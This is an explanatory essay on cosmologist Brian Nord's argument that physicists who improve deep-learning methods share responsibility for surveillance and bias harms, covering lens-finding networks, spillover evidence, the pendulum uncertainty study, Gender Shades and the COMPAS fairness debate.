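# Brian Nord on the ethics of AI and the responsibilities of physicists

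## Brian Nord's work and where he sets out his views

Brian Nord is a cosmologist at Fermilab, the US national particle physics laboratory near Chicago. In the mid-2010s he and a few colleagues popularised the use of deep learning to search telescope images. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nord has since argued that physicists who improve such methods share responsibility for the consequences when others use them on people, for instance to recognise faces or advise judges on sentences. He has made that case mostly in co-written papers, interviews and talks, so it matters who wrote or said each part.

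### Looking for lenses

Nord grew up in Wisconsin, studied physics at Johns Hopkins University and earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan, according to the MIT School of Science profile *Understanding our place in the universe*. He had planned to do string theory but went into cosmology instead. In *Meet the AAS Keynote Speakers*, an interview on Astrobites, a website run by astronomy graduate students, he recalled that string theory had come to seem too far from the questions he wanted to ask about the universe. In 2012, after a postdoctoral fellowship at Michigan, he moved to Fermilab and began studying strong gravitational lenses.

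A strong gravitational lens is a massive object, such as a galaxy, whose gravity visibly bends the light of something behind it. The background object then appears as an arc or as several images. Dark matter bends light just as visible matter does, so astronomers can use a lens to weigh matter they cannot see. Nord explained why this is useful in *Distortion*, a short first-person piece in University of Chicago Magazine. Each lens gives a little information about mass and distance, and hundreds together help show how the distribution of matter has changed and how fast the universe is expanding.

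Lenses are rare and odd-looking, and for thirty or forty years astronomers mostly found them by eye. Nord spent a few years doing this himself, going through thousands of candidates in terabytes of images. He told the technology site Gizmodo that around 2015 the thought of continuing that way made him "kind of sad", so he looked around and found deep learning. *A physicists’ guide to the ethics of artificial intelligence*, an article in the particle physics magazine Symmetry, dates the start of his machine learning work to 2016. The dates need not conflict, because he may well have spent some months reading and experimenting before he had a working search.

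### How a network finds a lens, or a face

A lens-finding network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image as a grid of brightness values and produces a score *p* between 0 and 1. Astronomers treat a high score as a sign of a lens. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, the first layer slides small blocks of weights across the grid and responds where the brightness changes sharply, as at an edge. Later layers combine those responses into larger shapes, such as a curve and then perhaps an arc around a bright blob.

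Nobody writes the rule for an arc into the program. Astronomers collect training data instead, thousands of images that each carry a label *y*, which is 1 for a lens and 0 for anything else. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. For each image the computer works out a penalty, commonly

L = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when the score agrees with the label and large when it does not. For a true lens, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The computer then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds of this the network can score images that were not in the training data.

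Astronomers know of too few real lenses to fill a training set, so they make artificial ones. Nord explained in the University of Chicago Magazine that they can write down the equations for light passing a lens, model the lens and the source, and add telescope noise. The results can fool people who have studied lens images for decades. This is one reason he thinks physics is a good place to experiment with AI. But a network may learn quirks of the simulations that real images lack. Nord told Astrobites that a mismatch between the training images and the images being tested is the main worry for anyone who only wants to find and classify things, and that existing tools can reduce it but not remove it.

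People still check the results, because lenses are so rare that even an accurate network can flag far more false alarms than lenses. Suppose a survey holds a million galaxy images, of which 100 contain lenses, and a network catches 90 per cent of the lenses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the other images. It would flag 90 lenses and about 10,000 false alarms. Someone has to go through those by eye, but that is far less work than checking a million. Nord conceded in the magazine piece that humans were sometimes still faster if you counted the labour of training the network. By the time of the Gizmodo interview, he was calling deep learning the standard way to find lenses.

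Almost nothing in this procedure is specific to galaxies. If an engineer swaps the training images for photographs of people, with names as labels, the same loop of penalty and adjustment will produce weights that respond to eyes and jawlines. Working face-recognition systems usually differ at the last stage, where they turn each photograph into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Two pictures of one person get similar lists even if that person was never in the training data. The design of the layers, the training method and much of the software carry over from galaxies to faces, but the finished weights mostly do not, so a network trained to find lenses cannot identify people. Nord's claim that better algorithms for science also improve surveillance therefore has to rest on the methods, not on any particular network that an astronomer has trained.

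Image-sorting is only one part of Nord's research. While engineers were building the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which measures the spectra of tens of millions of galaxies, he and colleagues wrote SPOKES, a program that simulates such an instrument from end to end. In 2019 he won one of five University of Chicago seed grants, under a joint programme with two national laboratories, to explore the use of AI in designing cosmology experiments (Fermilab, 2019). Gizmodo described a related idea of his as a "self-driving telescope" that would write and test its own hypotheses. He also studies the networks themselves. He and a postdoc tried several methods on a simple pendulum and found that off-the-shelf algorithms did not give usable estimates of their own uncertainty. This work is probably the most useful outside astronomy, since anyone who runs a network would benefit from a general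 way to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

In 2024, Symmetry described Nord as a scientist in Fermilab's AI Project Office and Cosmic Physics Center, which is the most recent dated description of his job. The University of Chicago's astrophysics department lists him as a CASE Associate, though the latest news of him on that page is from May 2021. An undated data science profile from the same university gives titles that appear to be older, including associate scientist in Fermilab's Machine Intelligence Group. He also held a visiting post at MIT through a programme named after Martin Luther King Jr. He joined the Laboratory for Nuclear Science there, hosted by the physicist Jesse Thaler, to work on AI for designing experiments and instruments.

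### Research culture and the strike of 2020

Nord also leads the Deep Skies Lab, a research group that brings astronomers together with AI specialists. He founded it with Camille Avestruz, then a postdoc at Chicago, and Joshua Peek of the Space Telescope Science Institute. It began as a journal club. The founders wanted it to produce results but also to be a different kind of workplace, with open methods, careful credit for ideas and a wider range of people. Nord summed up the aim to the MIT School of Science as "just humanity over productivity".

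In June 2020, after the police killings of George Floyd, Breonna Taylor and others, Nord worked with members of Particles for Justice, a group of physicists, to create the academic Strike for Black Lives. The organisers called on academics to take a stand against anti-Black racism, and those who joined stopped their ordinary work for a day. Nord also co-founded Change Now, which called for a list of actions to make Fermilab a more just workplace, and co-wrote Black Light, a curriculum on Black experiences. He later contributed to a set of papers on power and gatekeeping in physics. *How to Read the Snowmass White Papers on Power Dynamics in Physics*, by Hodari, Krammes and colleagues, introduces the set.

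Nord connects all this to the ethics of algorithms. His reasoning, pieced together from his interviews, seems to be that people choose the training data and decide which questions to ask of a new tool before its release, and that they tend to overlook harms that will not fall on them. So the make-up of a laboratory, and whether its junior or minority members feel free to speak, affects which harms its members notice. He told Gizmodo that homogeneous groups had built technologies and missed what an absent group would have seen, though he named no case at that point. He offered himself as a contrasting example, saying that as one of the few Black scientists where he works, he is aware of dangers that most of his colleagues do not face.

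The argument is plausible about noticing harm but weaker on preventing it, because anyone can use a better image-recognition method once it is published, however good the culture of the laboratory that developed it. Nord seems to see this, since he asks for outside oversight as well as better laboratories. He is also wary of the usual institutional remedy of equity, diversity and inclusion. These "are not equivalent to justice", he told Astrobites, and efforts in their name can draw attention away from it.

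### Snowmass and Astro2020

Two of the written sources come from planning exercises, and it helps to know how much weight such documents carry.

Astro2020 was the survey that set priorities for US astronomy in the 2020s. Anyone in the field could offer advice by submitting a white paper, a position paper with recommendations, and a committee drew on these when it wrote the survey's report. *Algorithms and Statistical Models for Scientific Discovery in the Petabyte Era* (Nord, Connolly and colleagues, 2019) was one of these white papers. Nord is the first of its 38 authors and the corresponding author. Avestruz and Peek also signed it, as did two people from Google. Five of its six recommendations cover funding for new algorithms, automated "discovery engines", work with industry and other fields, training, and the open publication of code. The sixth is that astronomers should discuss the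 social uses of the algorithms to which they contribute, and a three-paragraph section supports it. The signatures alone don't show that all 38 people had thought hard about that section.

Snowmass is the equivalent exercise for particle physics, with one more stage. According to a newsletter from Snowmass (2020), the community first works out its scientific vision, and a separate panel, the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5), then turns that vision into a ten-year strategic plan. Physicists could submit letters of interest (LOIs) or contributed papers. A letter was an informal document of at most two pages, due between April and August 2020, which helped the organisers plan a meeting that October. In Snowmass' *Letters of Interest*, the instructions to authors, the organisers wrote that they "never intended for LOIs to be essential". Contributed papers, which include white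 papers, counted for more because they went into the published proceedings, as Snowmass' *July 2020 Newsletter* (2020) explained.

*Community Engagement Frontier* (2022) reports that the part of Snowmass dealing with education, diversity, public policy and similar subjects received about a hundred letters, which their authors and organisers condensed into 35 contributed papers. The letters included Nord's on AI, which appears in the organisers' working list, Snowmass' *CommF3 LoI Organization*, as "Ethical Implications for Computational Research and the Roles of Scientists". The list has at least three more letters under his name, on the Snowmass process itself, public engagement and the need for a change of culture. The AI letter is good evidence of what Nord wanted on the agenda in 2020, but very little evidence of what particle physicists as a body believed.

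### The sources in order of date

| Date | Source | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Astro2020 white paper by Nord and colleagues | 38 authors jointly |
| 2020 | Letter on the ethics of computational research, in the list kept by Snowmass | Nord as contact author |
| 8 January 2021 | Interview with Astrobites before his plenary talk | Nord, with the interviewer's commentary |
| January 2021 | Interview with Gizmodo | Nord, edited and condensed |
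| After June 2020, exact date unknown | Profile by the MIT School of Science | A staff writer, quoting Nord |
| 6 May 2024 | Article in Symmetry | A journalist, quoting Nord and others |

Some of these dates come from other people's listings. The Gizmodo interview fits a news item about Nord and algorithmic accountability on the University of Chicago page, dated 27 January 2021, and in the interview he refers to a Snowmass white paper that had yet to be written. SLAC (2024), the national laboratory in California, listed the Symmetry article under 6 May 2024, which agrees with the run of AI articles that Symmetry (2024) published that April and May. The MIT profile must be later than the June 2020 strike, because its author describes the strike.

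Nord's plenary talk at the American Astronomical Society's 237th meeting was scheduled for 11 January 2021. He told Astrobites beforehand that half of it would cover the history of machine learning in astronomy, and the other half would cover the role that scientists who build these tools have in their effects on society. The title of his lecture in Texas on 29 January 2020, as announced in UT Austin's *Physics Colloquium* (2020), had already paired the two subjects, referring to the "promise and peril" of AI in cosmology and society. He spoke about both again at Harvard in April 2021 (Nord, 2021).

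The closest thing to an essay by Nord alone is an undated piece in the University of Chicago Magazine, from about a year after Deep Skies began. It is mainly about lenses. A few tentative paragraphs near the end discuss ethics; he hopes "to learn more about the ethics of AI" and to pass on the views of people who put it first. The full-length essay on physicists' duties is by a colleague, the physicist Savannah Thais, who argues in *Physicists Must Engage with AI Ethics, Now* that physicists who use AI and drive its development cannot separate themselves from its effects. Nord named her to Gizmodo as someone who had reached the same conclusion, but her arguments should not be attributed to him.

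Some of the historical parallels in these sources come from the writers rather than from Nord. In Symmetry, the journalist brings up the Manhattan Project and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left it. In the MIT profile, the line about great power and great responsibility is the staff writer's, alluding to the comic books Nord read as a boy. Nord himself drew the comparison with nuclear weapons in the magazine piece, where he likened the present stage of AI to the first half of the twentieth century. The white paper, which has 38 authors, cites nuclear technology and satellite positioning as earlier cases in which physicists and astronomers helped create something that others put to use.

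## The argument that better algorithms for science also improve surveillance

The three paragraphs on ethics in the 2019 white paper are the fullest written version of Nord's argument about what scientists' algorithms do outside science. He has repeated it more briefly in interviews since. Neither he nor his co-authors laid it out formally, but it has four steps:

1. Scientists improve general methods, such as deep learning, in order to do better science.
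2. People outside science adopt the improvements.
3. Some of those people use the improved methods in ways that harm others.
4. Anyone who foreseeably contributes to a harm shares responsibility for it.

If all four steps are true, physicists who improve AI share responsibility for some of the harm it causes, including through surveillance. The second step is about spillover, which happens when people outside science use a method that scientists improved for their own work.

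### Where the steps come from

Nord and colleagues argued that because so many computer systems already include AI algorithms, people will probably adopt any generally useful advance quickly. They concluded that those who help advance the algorithms "may be contributing to changes outside of a narrow technical purpose". They described astronomers as "poised to contribute", which is a prediction rather than a report of past contributions. As examples of harm, they cited deepfakes, job automation, algorithms in criminal justice, and surveillance by face recognition, with a reference for each but no further argument.

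Nord has made this argument more strongly when speaking for himself. He told the MIT School of Science that if AI works better for science, it works better for facial recognition, and so "I'm working against myself". In 2024 he told Symmetry that if he made his tools fundamentally better for his own research, it was "highly likely" that they would get better elsewhere too. "I'm essentially building technologies to surveil myself," he added. The paper may be milder only because a text with 38 signatories has to be more cautious than an interview. Neither the MIT profile nor the Symmetry article gives an example of an astronomer's improvement that ended up in a surveillance system.

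Nord's remark about surveilling himself only makes sense if he means the harm face recognition can do when it works well. An accurate system lets whoever runs it follow anyone through a crowd. Face recognition can also hurt people by making mistakes, as when police arrest the wrong person, but a more accurate algorithm should make that rarer.

The step from contribution to responsibility is the least defended. According to the white paper, astronomers face "ethical questions" and should do more to "reckon with" the effects of their work. Three years later, Nord was the third of 11 authors on another white paper, for Snowmass. *Machine Learning and Cosmology* (Dvorkin, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2022) closed its recommendations by asking researchers to consider their responsibility towards society and assess the potential for harm. Responsibility can mean blame for what has happened or a duty to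 do something about what might happen. The wording of both papers fits duty much better than blame. That makes the argument easier to defend, since even a fairly small chance of contributing to harm can oblige someone to think about it.

### Three things an astronomer might do with a network

Whether spillover happens depends largely on whether the astronomer has changed the method. Someone who downloads a standard image network and trains it on pictures of galaxies may produce excellent astronomy, but leaves the method as it was. According to Dvorkin and colleagues, this was normal until recently, as cosmologists had "borrowed wholesale" from computer science.

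Nord's own start in the field is an example. He told the journalist Sophia Chen that he was looking for other algorithms when he came across facial recognition by accident, and it turned out to work on galaxies. (Chen wrote the article for WIRED, according to *Super cool physics and AI (and Ethics)* by Nallur, an AI ethicist she interviewed for it.) The method therefore moved from faces to galaxies, whereas his argument requires methods to move from science to surveillance. Nord and colleagues also remarked that statisticians and computer scientists do not regard applying an existing method to a new problem as a significant contribution to their fields, so for this kind of work the first step of the argument is mostly false.

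People still leave astronomy in such cases. Dvorkin and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 60 per cent of physics college graduates end up in the private sector, and that over half of those go into engineering or computational sciences. That is at least three in ten of all graduates. Some of them will have learned to train networks on galaxy data and will go on to train them on other data. This is a good reason to teach students about the consequences of AI, but it would be just as good a reason if physicists never improved an algorithm.

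A second astronomer might build a network for data on the celestial sphere. Ordinary convolutional networks are designed for flat, rectangular images. The sky is not flat, and flattening it stretches some regions more than others, much as a world map stretches Greenland. The same pattern then looks different in different places, and a block of weights that recognises it in one may miss it in another. Cosmologists have therefore developed networks that work on the sphere directly. Ideally such a network *f* satisfies

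*f*(*Rx*) = *R f*(*x*)

for every rotation *R*, where *x* is a map of the sky and *f*(*x*) is the map that the network produces from it. If you rotate the sky, the output rotates with it and is otherwise unchanged.

This adds to the methods of machine learning, so the first step of the argument holds, but the second is doubtful. Dvorkin and colleagues point out that such needs often differ from those of mainstream computer vision, where researchers mostly work on ordinary photographs. An engineer with footage from a street camera has little use for a network designed for the whole sky. Cameras that record in every direction do produce spherical images, so surveillance might use such a network, but that's a guess.

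The last kind of work, improving a general method of training or inference, fits Nord's argument best. The nearest example in the 2022 paper is simulation-based inference. Suppose a cosmologist wants to infer parameters θ, such as the amount of dark matter, from data *x*. She can simulate the data that any θ would produce, but the simulation is too complicated for her to calculate *p*(*x* | θ), the probability of the data given the parameters. Instead she runs it many times with different values of θ and trains a network on the pairs of θ and simulated data. Given real data, the network then estimates *p*(θ | *x*), how plausible each value of θ is.

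Dvorkin and colleagues write that research inspired by cosmology has motivated efficient methods of this kind. They also cite a test in which the usual algorithms were overconfident, and recommend checking for this. For instance, if a method gives ranges that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, one can run it on simulated data, where the true value is known, and count how often they do. Anyone with a good simulator could use these methods and this check, and that might include an epidemiologist or an aircraft designer. But a face-recognition company does not normally have a simulator whose parameters it wants to infer, so the example is better evidence that algorithms spread from science to other fields in general than that they spread to surveillance.

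Domain adaptation would be a more direct route. These techniques help a network trained on one set of images work on another by making it rely on features that both sets share. Cosmologists want this because their simulations differ from real images. A company whose cameras differ from those that took its training photographs has much the same problem, so an improvement for one would probably help the other. In the 2022 paper, though, cosmologists were still showing that existing techniques worked on their data.

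Nord, however, believes that physicists' fundamental approach could affect the foundations of AI. He and his co-authors argued in 2019 that the shape and size of scientific data drive the development of new algorithms. In a talk abstract published by LSST, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's sky survey, Nord called it essential "that we mindfully guide" AI's development. If he is right about physicists' influence, the third kind of work will become more common and the spillover argument will get stronger. It would also be hard for physicists to justify telling funders that they will transform AI while telling critics that they merely use it.

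The 2019 white paper calls for astronomers to be required to publish their algorithms openly. This helps make science reproducible, but it also lets surveillance companies read and run those algorithms. The paper doesn't discuss this tension, even in its section on ethics.

### From research papers to surveillance patents

The best evidence on whether vision research reaches surveillance comes from outside physics. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues linked more than 19,000 papers from the main computer-vision conference, dated between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

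Six people first read a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, each patent citing one of the papers. They recorded the most personal kind of data that each technology extracts. The data were about people in 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents. Bodies or body parts, such as faces, were the subject in 71 per cent of the papers and 65 per cent of the patents, and most of the rest concerned places where people live and work. Only 1 per cent of each dealt exclusively with non-human things.

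For the whole collection, the researchers used the sample to compile a list of words that indicate surveillance, then searched the patents for them by computer. They counted a paper as contributing to surveillance if any patent citing it contained any of the words. Among papers with patent citations, the share that met this test rose from 50 per cent in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s, and the number of such papers rose more than fivefold. Most of that growth came from the increase in papers with patent citations, which rose from 664 to 2,327, a factor of 3.5, while the surveillance share grew by a factor of about 1.6.

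The counting method also makes high percentages likely. Roughly half of the patents, more than 11,000, contained an indicator word. If such patents were scattered at random, a paper cited by one patent would have an even chance of being linked to surveillance, and a paper cited by three would have a chance of 1 − (½)³, or seven in eight. Kalluri and colleagues found that more than half of the papers cited by patents had such links at 74 per cent of institutions and in 69 per cent of subfields, and they call this a norm of the whole field. I think the finding is less striking than it sounds. Their definition of surveillance is also broad enough to include traffic modelling, and a patent can cite a paper as background without using its method. The hand-read sample is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the word list.

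According to a Nature Asia research press release (2025), a later version appeared in Nature as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, with the same main figures. In an accompanying commentary, Jathan Sadowski wrote of "an intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance applications". Trinity College Dublin, where one of the lead researchers works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and MIT as the institutions whose papers contribute most to surveillance technology.

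The study gives Nord's argument limited support because it covers one computer-vision conference and has no separate figure for physics. It is good evidence that surveillance companies and others draw on the field from which astronomers borrowed, but it does not show that they draw on astronomers' work. The researchers also concentrated on uses that papers and patents openly declare, so that nobody could dismiss the results as unforeseen misuse, whereas Nord is worried about unforeseen, or at least unintended, uses. A paper about galaxies would belong to the 1 per cent. However, the researchers noticed while reading that some papers that do not mention human data led to patents for monitoring people, which is the observation closest to Nord's claim.

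One could test his claim with the same method, by collecting physicists' machine-learning papers and tracing the patents that cite them. A high count would be the first direct evidence of spillover from physics, though a low count would not rule it out, since patents don't record every reuse of open code or where graduates go to work.

### Objections

Many astronomers would reply that their models don't affect anybody. Lilianne Nakazono, a graduate student in São Paulo, made this point in *Panel Discussion* (Cabrera, Hong and colleagues, 2022), a published discussion among five researchers. She wrote that the worst astronomers can do with AI is to tell a galaxy "you are a star!" But she also wrote that ethics is involved in everything scientists produce, and that harassment of students is a bigger problem for the profession than AI.

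Nakazono is right that the finished model can't recognise people, but Nord's argument is about methods. Yuan-Sen Ting, another member of the panel, unintentionally supports that argument. He recommended astronomical data to AI researchers because in almost all cases the data are free from many of the ethical concerns they face elsewhere. He also expected the physical symmetries in the data to "challenge and advance our mathematical understanding of deep learning". If he is right about the symmetries, work on astronomical data can improve deep learning for everyone, including people whose own data do raise ethical concerns. Savannah Thais told Symmetry that physicists' models and everyone else's belong to a single "ecosystem".

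A harder objection is that one scientist's contribution is tiny. Commercial gain has guided the rapid progress of AI, as Nord's co-authors acknowledged in 2022, and companies would have built face recognition if no astronomer had ever trained a network. On this view, a person who makes no difference to an outcome bears no responsibility for it. The usual reply is that this view would excuse everyone whenever enough people contribute to a harm, even if together they cause all of it. That reply works better for computer vision researchers than for astronomers, who may not have made a noticeable difference even as a group. Still, a very small contribution may be enough to oblige astronomers to spend an afternoon thinking about who else will use their code, though it seems too little to oblige them to give up a career.

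It would be unreasonable to blame a cosmologist for a use of a general method that no one had thought of, but surveillance was foreseeable. By 2019 face recognition was in wide use, and Nord had come to his work on galaxies through it, so ignorance is a poor excuse for that use. It's much less clear what physicists should foresee from better estimates of uncertainty. These might lead police to distrust a doubtful match, or they might make a department confident enough to buy the system.

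Spillover also has benefits. A network that sorts images better may help a radiologist as well as a police force, and the four steps don't establish which effect is larger. This doesn't refute Nord, who hopes AI will speed up science enormously and isn't asking physicists to stop. But while the argument gives physicists a reason to pay attention to where their methods go, it isn't by itself a reason to stop improving them.

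### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nord and his co-authors discussed their two precedents, nuclear technology and satellite positioning, in a single sentence. The writer at Symmetry expanded on the nuclear case by discussing the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the project, observed in his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture that people often do fundamental work "without giving much thought to the impact" of that work on society. Thais told the magazine that she sees the same pattern among physicists who work on AI.

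Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made a similar comparison in the WIRED article. He said he felt "quite responsible" for the part that "my tribe, physicists" had played in creating the danger of an accidental nuclear war. Tegmark's worry that AI might be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity is independent of Nord's, which is about governments and companies that watch and judge particular people, some of whom they already treat badly.

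In the University of Chicago Magazine, Nord compares present-day AI with the first half of the twentieth century. The analogy holds best for the years before the Manhattan Project. Physicists who studied the nucleus in the early 1930s were not trying to make a weapon, but others later used their findings to build one. An astronomer who improves a training method is in roughly the same position.

The Manhattan Project is a poor analogy for AI research in astronomy. Rotblat's colleagues knew they were building a bomb, while astronomers are looking for gravitational lenses. Physicists were essential to the bomb but not to face recognition. Governments can also guard plutonium more easily than they can stop people from copying a published algorithm. Rotblat's example is therefore of limited use to a physicist with doubts about AI. He could stop working on a weapon that didn't exist yet, but an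 astronomer who quits leaves all of her published methods in circulation.

Satellite positioning is the less dramatic comparison and, I think, the better one. It is a plain example of dual use, where a technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. The same signals can guide an ambulance or a missile, and anything that makes them more accurate helps both.

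Military AI is a separate subject from the bomb as a historical parallel, and the harms Nord names in the white paper, the MIT profile and Symmetry are civilian. At an event where another discussion dealt with quantum computing and national security, he said that "we're already behind on setting ground rules for these technologies" (Fermilab, 2019). He added that the technologies, left to themselves, could increase "power asymmetries in society". That could apply to an army as easily as to a police force or an employer, but he did not mention weapons in the remark.

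## Bias in data and the concentration of power

Nord told Gizmodo that people choose the training data, so their biases get into whatever learns from it. The risk is "biased measurements of the universe" when the data show galaxies, and discrimination and heavier surveillance when they show faces. He also said his biggest fear was that people who already have access to technology would keep using it to subjugate people who are already oppressed.

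He makes three claims here without separating them: skewed data distort measurements, skewed data harm people, and even an accurate system can strengthen those who already hold power. The first two concern algorithmic bias, which is systematic error that affects some groups of people or kinds of object more than others. The third, like Nord's remark about surveilling himself, doesn't depend on error, and reducing bias can concentrate power further. For instance, training face recognition on more photographs of Black people to reduce its errors would also help the police track them.

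### Errors about the universe

Supernova surveys are one example of how astronomical data can be biased. The surest way to tell what has exploded is to take a follow-up spectrum, but astronomers do this for fewer than 5 per cent of the short-lived events reported, according to Dvorkin and colleagues. Bright events are easier to follow up, so they are probably overrepresented in any training set with reliable labels. A network trained on that set may do worse on faint supernovae, many of which are faint because they are far away. Cosmologists use one type of supernova to measure how the universe expands. An error that grows with distance would shift their results, and collecting more of the same data would not average it out.

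Physicists who measure the universe's expansion rate need to know how far off their answer might be, while those who only want to find supernovae can check the doubtful ones. Nord told Astrobites that deep learning is "not great at giving error estimates" that a physicist can readily interpret. Physicists distinguish statistical uncertainty, which shows up as scatter when they repeat a measurement, from systematic uncertainty, which may come from the instrument or the theory. Neural networks don't output their errors in those terms. In 2024 Nord told Symmetry that there was still "no robust way to interpret the errors" of an AI method as physicists would interpret a statistic.

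He had tested this on a pendulum. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, simulated a standard student experiment, in which one works out the strength of gravity *g* from the pendulum's length *L* and the time *T* that it takes to swing back and forth:

*g* = 4π²*L* / *T*²

Each simulated pendulum came with 13 measurements, including ten timings of the swing, and the networks learned from 90,000 of these pendulums to predict *g*. Because the problem is so simple, anyone can calculate the correct uncertainty by hand and compare it with the network's.

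João Caldeira, who did the computing, tried three standard methods. A deep ensemble is the same network trained several times from different random starting weights. Concrete dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run. In a Bayesian neural network, every weight is a range of plausible values instead of a single number. All three produce a set of predictions μ₁, μ₂ and so on, each with its own estimate σ₁, σ₂ and so on of the noise in the data. The total uncertainty σ then follows from

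σ² = (average of the σᵢ²) + (variance of the μᵢ).

The variance measures how much the predictions disagree, which should reveal when the network is out of its depth.

In the first test the noise in each timing ranged from 1 to 5 per cent. Averaging ten timings divides the noise by √10, and squaring *T* doubles its effect, so the timings should have contributed between 0.6 and 3.2 per cent to the uncertainty in *g*. But each method predicted about the same percentage for every pendulum. The networks had learned the average noise in the training data but not how it varied. When Caldeira and Nord widened the range to 20 per cent, all three methods began to follow the correct values. They warned that a network that has learned only the average noise can still do very well on a common check, which counts how often the true value falls within the predicted range.

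The methods did worse outside the range of the training data, in which *g* was always between 5 and 15 metres per second squared. Given pendulums with stronger gravity, the networks predicted values near 15 and never above it, and their stated uncertainties were far smaller than their actual errors. With concrete dropout, the predictions for most inputs hardly differed from one another. Deep ensembles did best overall, so Caldeira and Nord recommended them. They also advised users to check that the uncertainty varies from case to case and, if it doesn't, to add noisier examples.

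A network trained on simulated galaxies may have a similar problem when it is applied to real ones. But Caldeira and Nord tested small networks on a toy problem in 2020, and did not claim that their comparison was definitive. Nord's remark to Symmetry also seems a little too strong, even for 2024. Physicists could already test a network's stated ranges on simulated data, as Dvorkin and colleagues had recommended two years earlier, though this works only if the simulations resemble the sky. Neither the 2020 comparison nor the remark is a guide to the best methods of 2026. Still, the remedies they point to are technical, such as more varied training data, several networks instead of one, and tests on cases with known answers.

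### Errors about people

Nord named Joy Buolamwini to Gizmodo as a founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru, another computer scientist, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist settled the skin types. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The portraits should have been easy to classify because they were official photographs with steady light and a fixed pose.

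Existing test sets had helped to hide the problem. In one of the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women. A program that misclassified 35 per cent of those women and 1 per cent of everyone else would have an overall error of about 2.5 per cent on that set, and its maker could advertise an accuracy above 97 per cent. The remedy is to report results for each group separately and then collect the missing examples.

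The study has limits as evidence for Nord's claim. Guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying them, so the figures don't measure how often police software identifies the wrong person. They describe products from about 2017, not current ones. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't inspect the companies' training data. A shortage of dark-skinned faces in that data is the likely explanation, but they also noted that default camera settings suit lighter skin.

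Another of Nord's examples, which he described to Gizmodo without naming the paper, is a network intended to speed up the selection of PhD students. It was trained on records of whom universities had accepted and rejected. The label for each applicant was a decision by professors, with whatever prejudices they had, and Nord thought it should have been obvious that the network would "bake in the biases". He is right about the biases, because such a network learns to predict whom a committee would admit, not who would do well. More data would not help, since the network would only imitate the committees more closely. A better label, such as whether students finished their degrees, would help somewhat, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

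### The risk score that changed Nord's mind

Nord dates his concern about AI to *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. He told Gizmodo that he had spent the previous few years getting excited about neural networks, and then saw that applications that could harm him as a Black man were already in use.

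However, COMPAS is an odd example for a critic of deep learning. Its maker, Northpointe, combined questionnaire answers with criminal records, using a formula that grew out of sociological research. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point out in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that it is not a modern machine-learning method, so no physicist's improvement to neural networks could have made it better or worse. COMPAS is relevant to what institutions do with predictions about people, but it is not evidence of spillover from science.

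ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the journalists' method. They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for people arrested in 2013 and 2014. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They then looked for a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and other minor matters. They had a full two years of records for 7,214 people.

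Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score. The errors tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, now called equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It mainly argued that a high score meant much the same regardless of race. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended.

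Both sides' figures were correct. Suppose that 50 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 30 of 100 in another. In each group, a score flags 70 per cent of the reoffenders, and 70 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffend and have a flag | 35 | 21 |
| Have a flag but don't reoffend | 15 | 9 |
| Don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who don't reoffend | 30% | about 13% |

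A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general formula. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), *V* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, then the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is

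*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*).

If *V* and *M* are the same for two groups but *p* is not, the result has to differ. In the Broward data, *p* was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, similarly proved that when scores are probabilities, three natural conditions of fairness can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem also applies to human judges.

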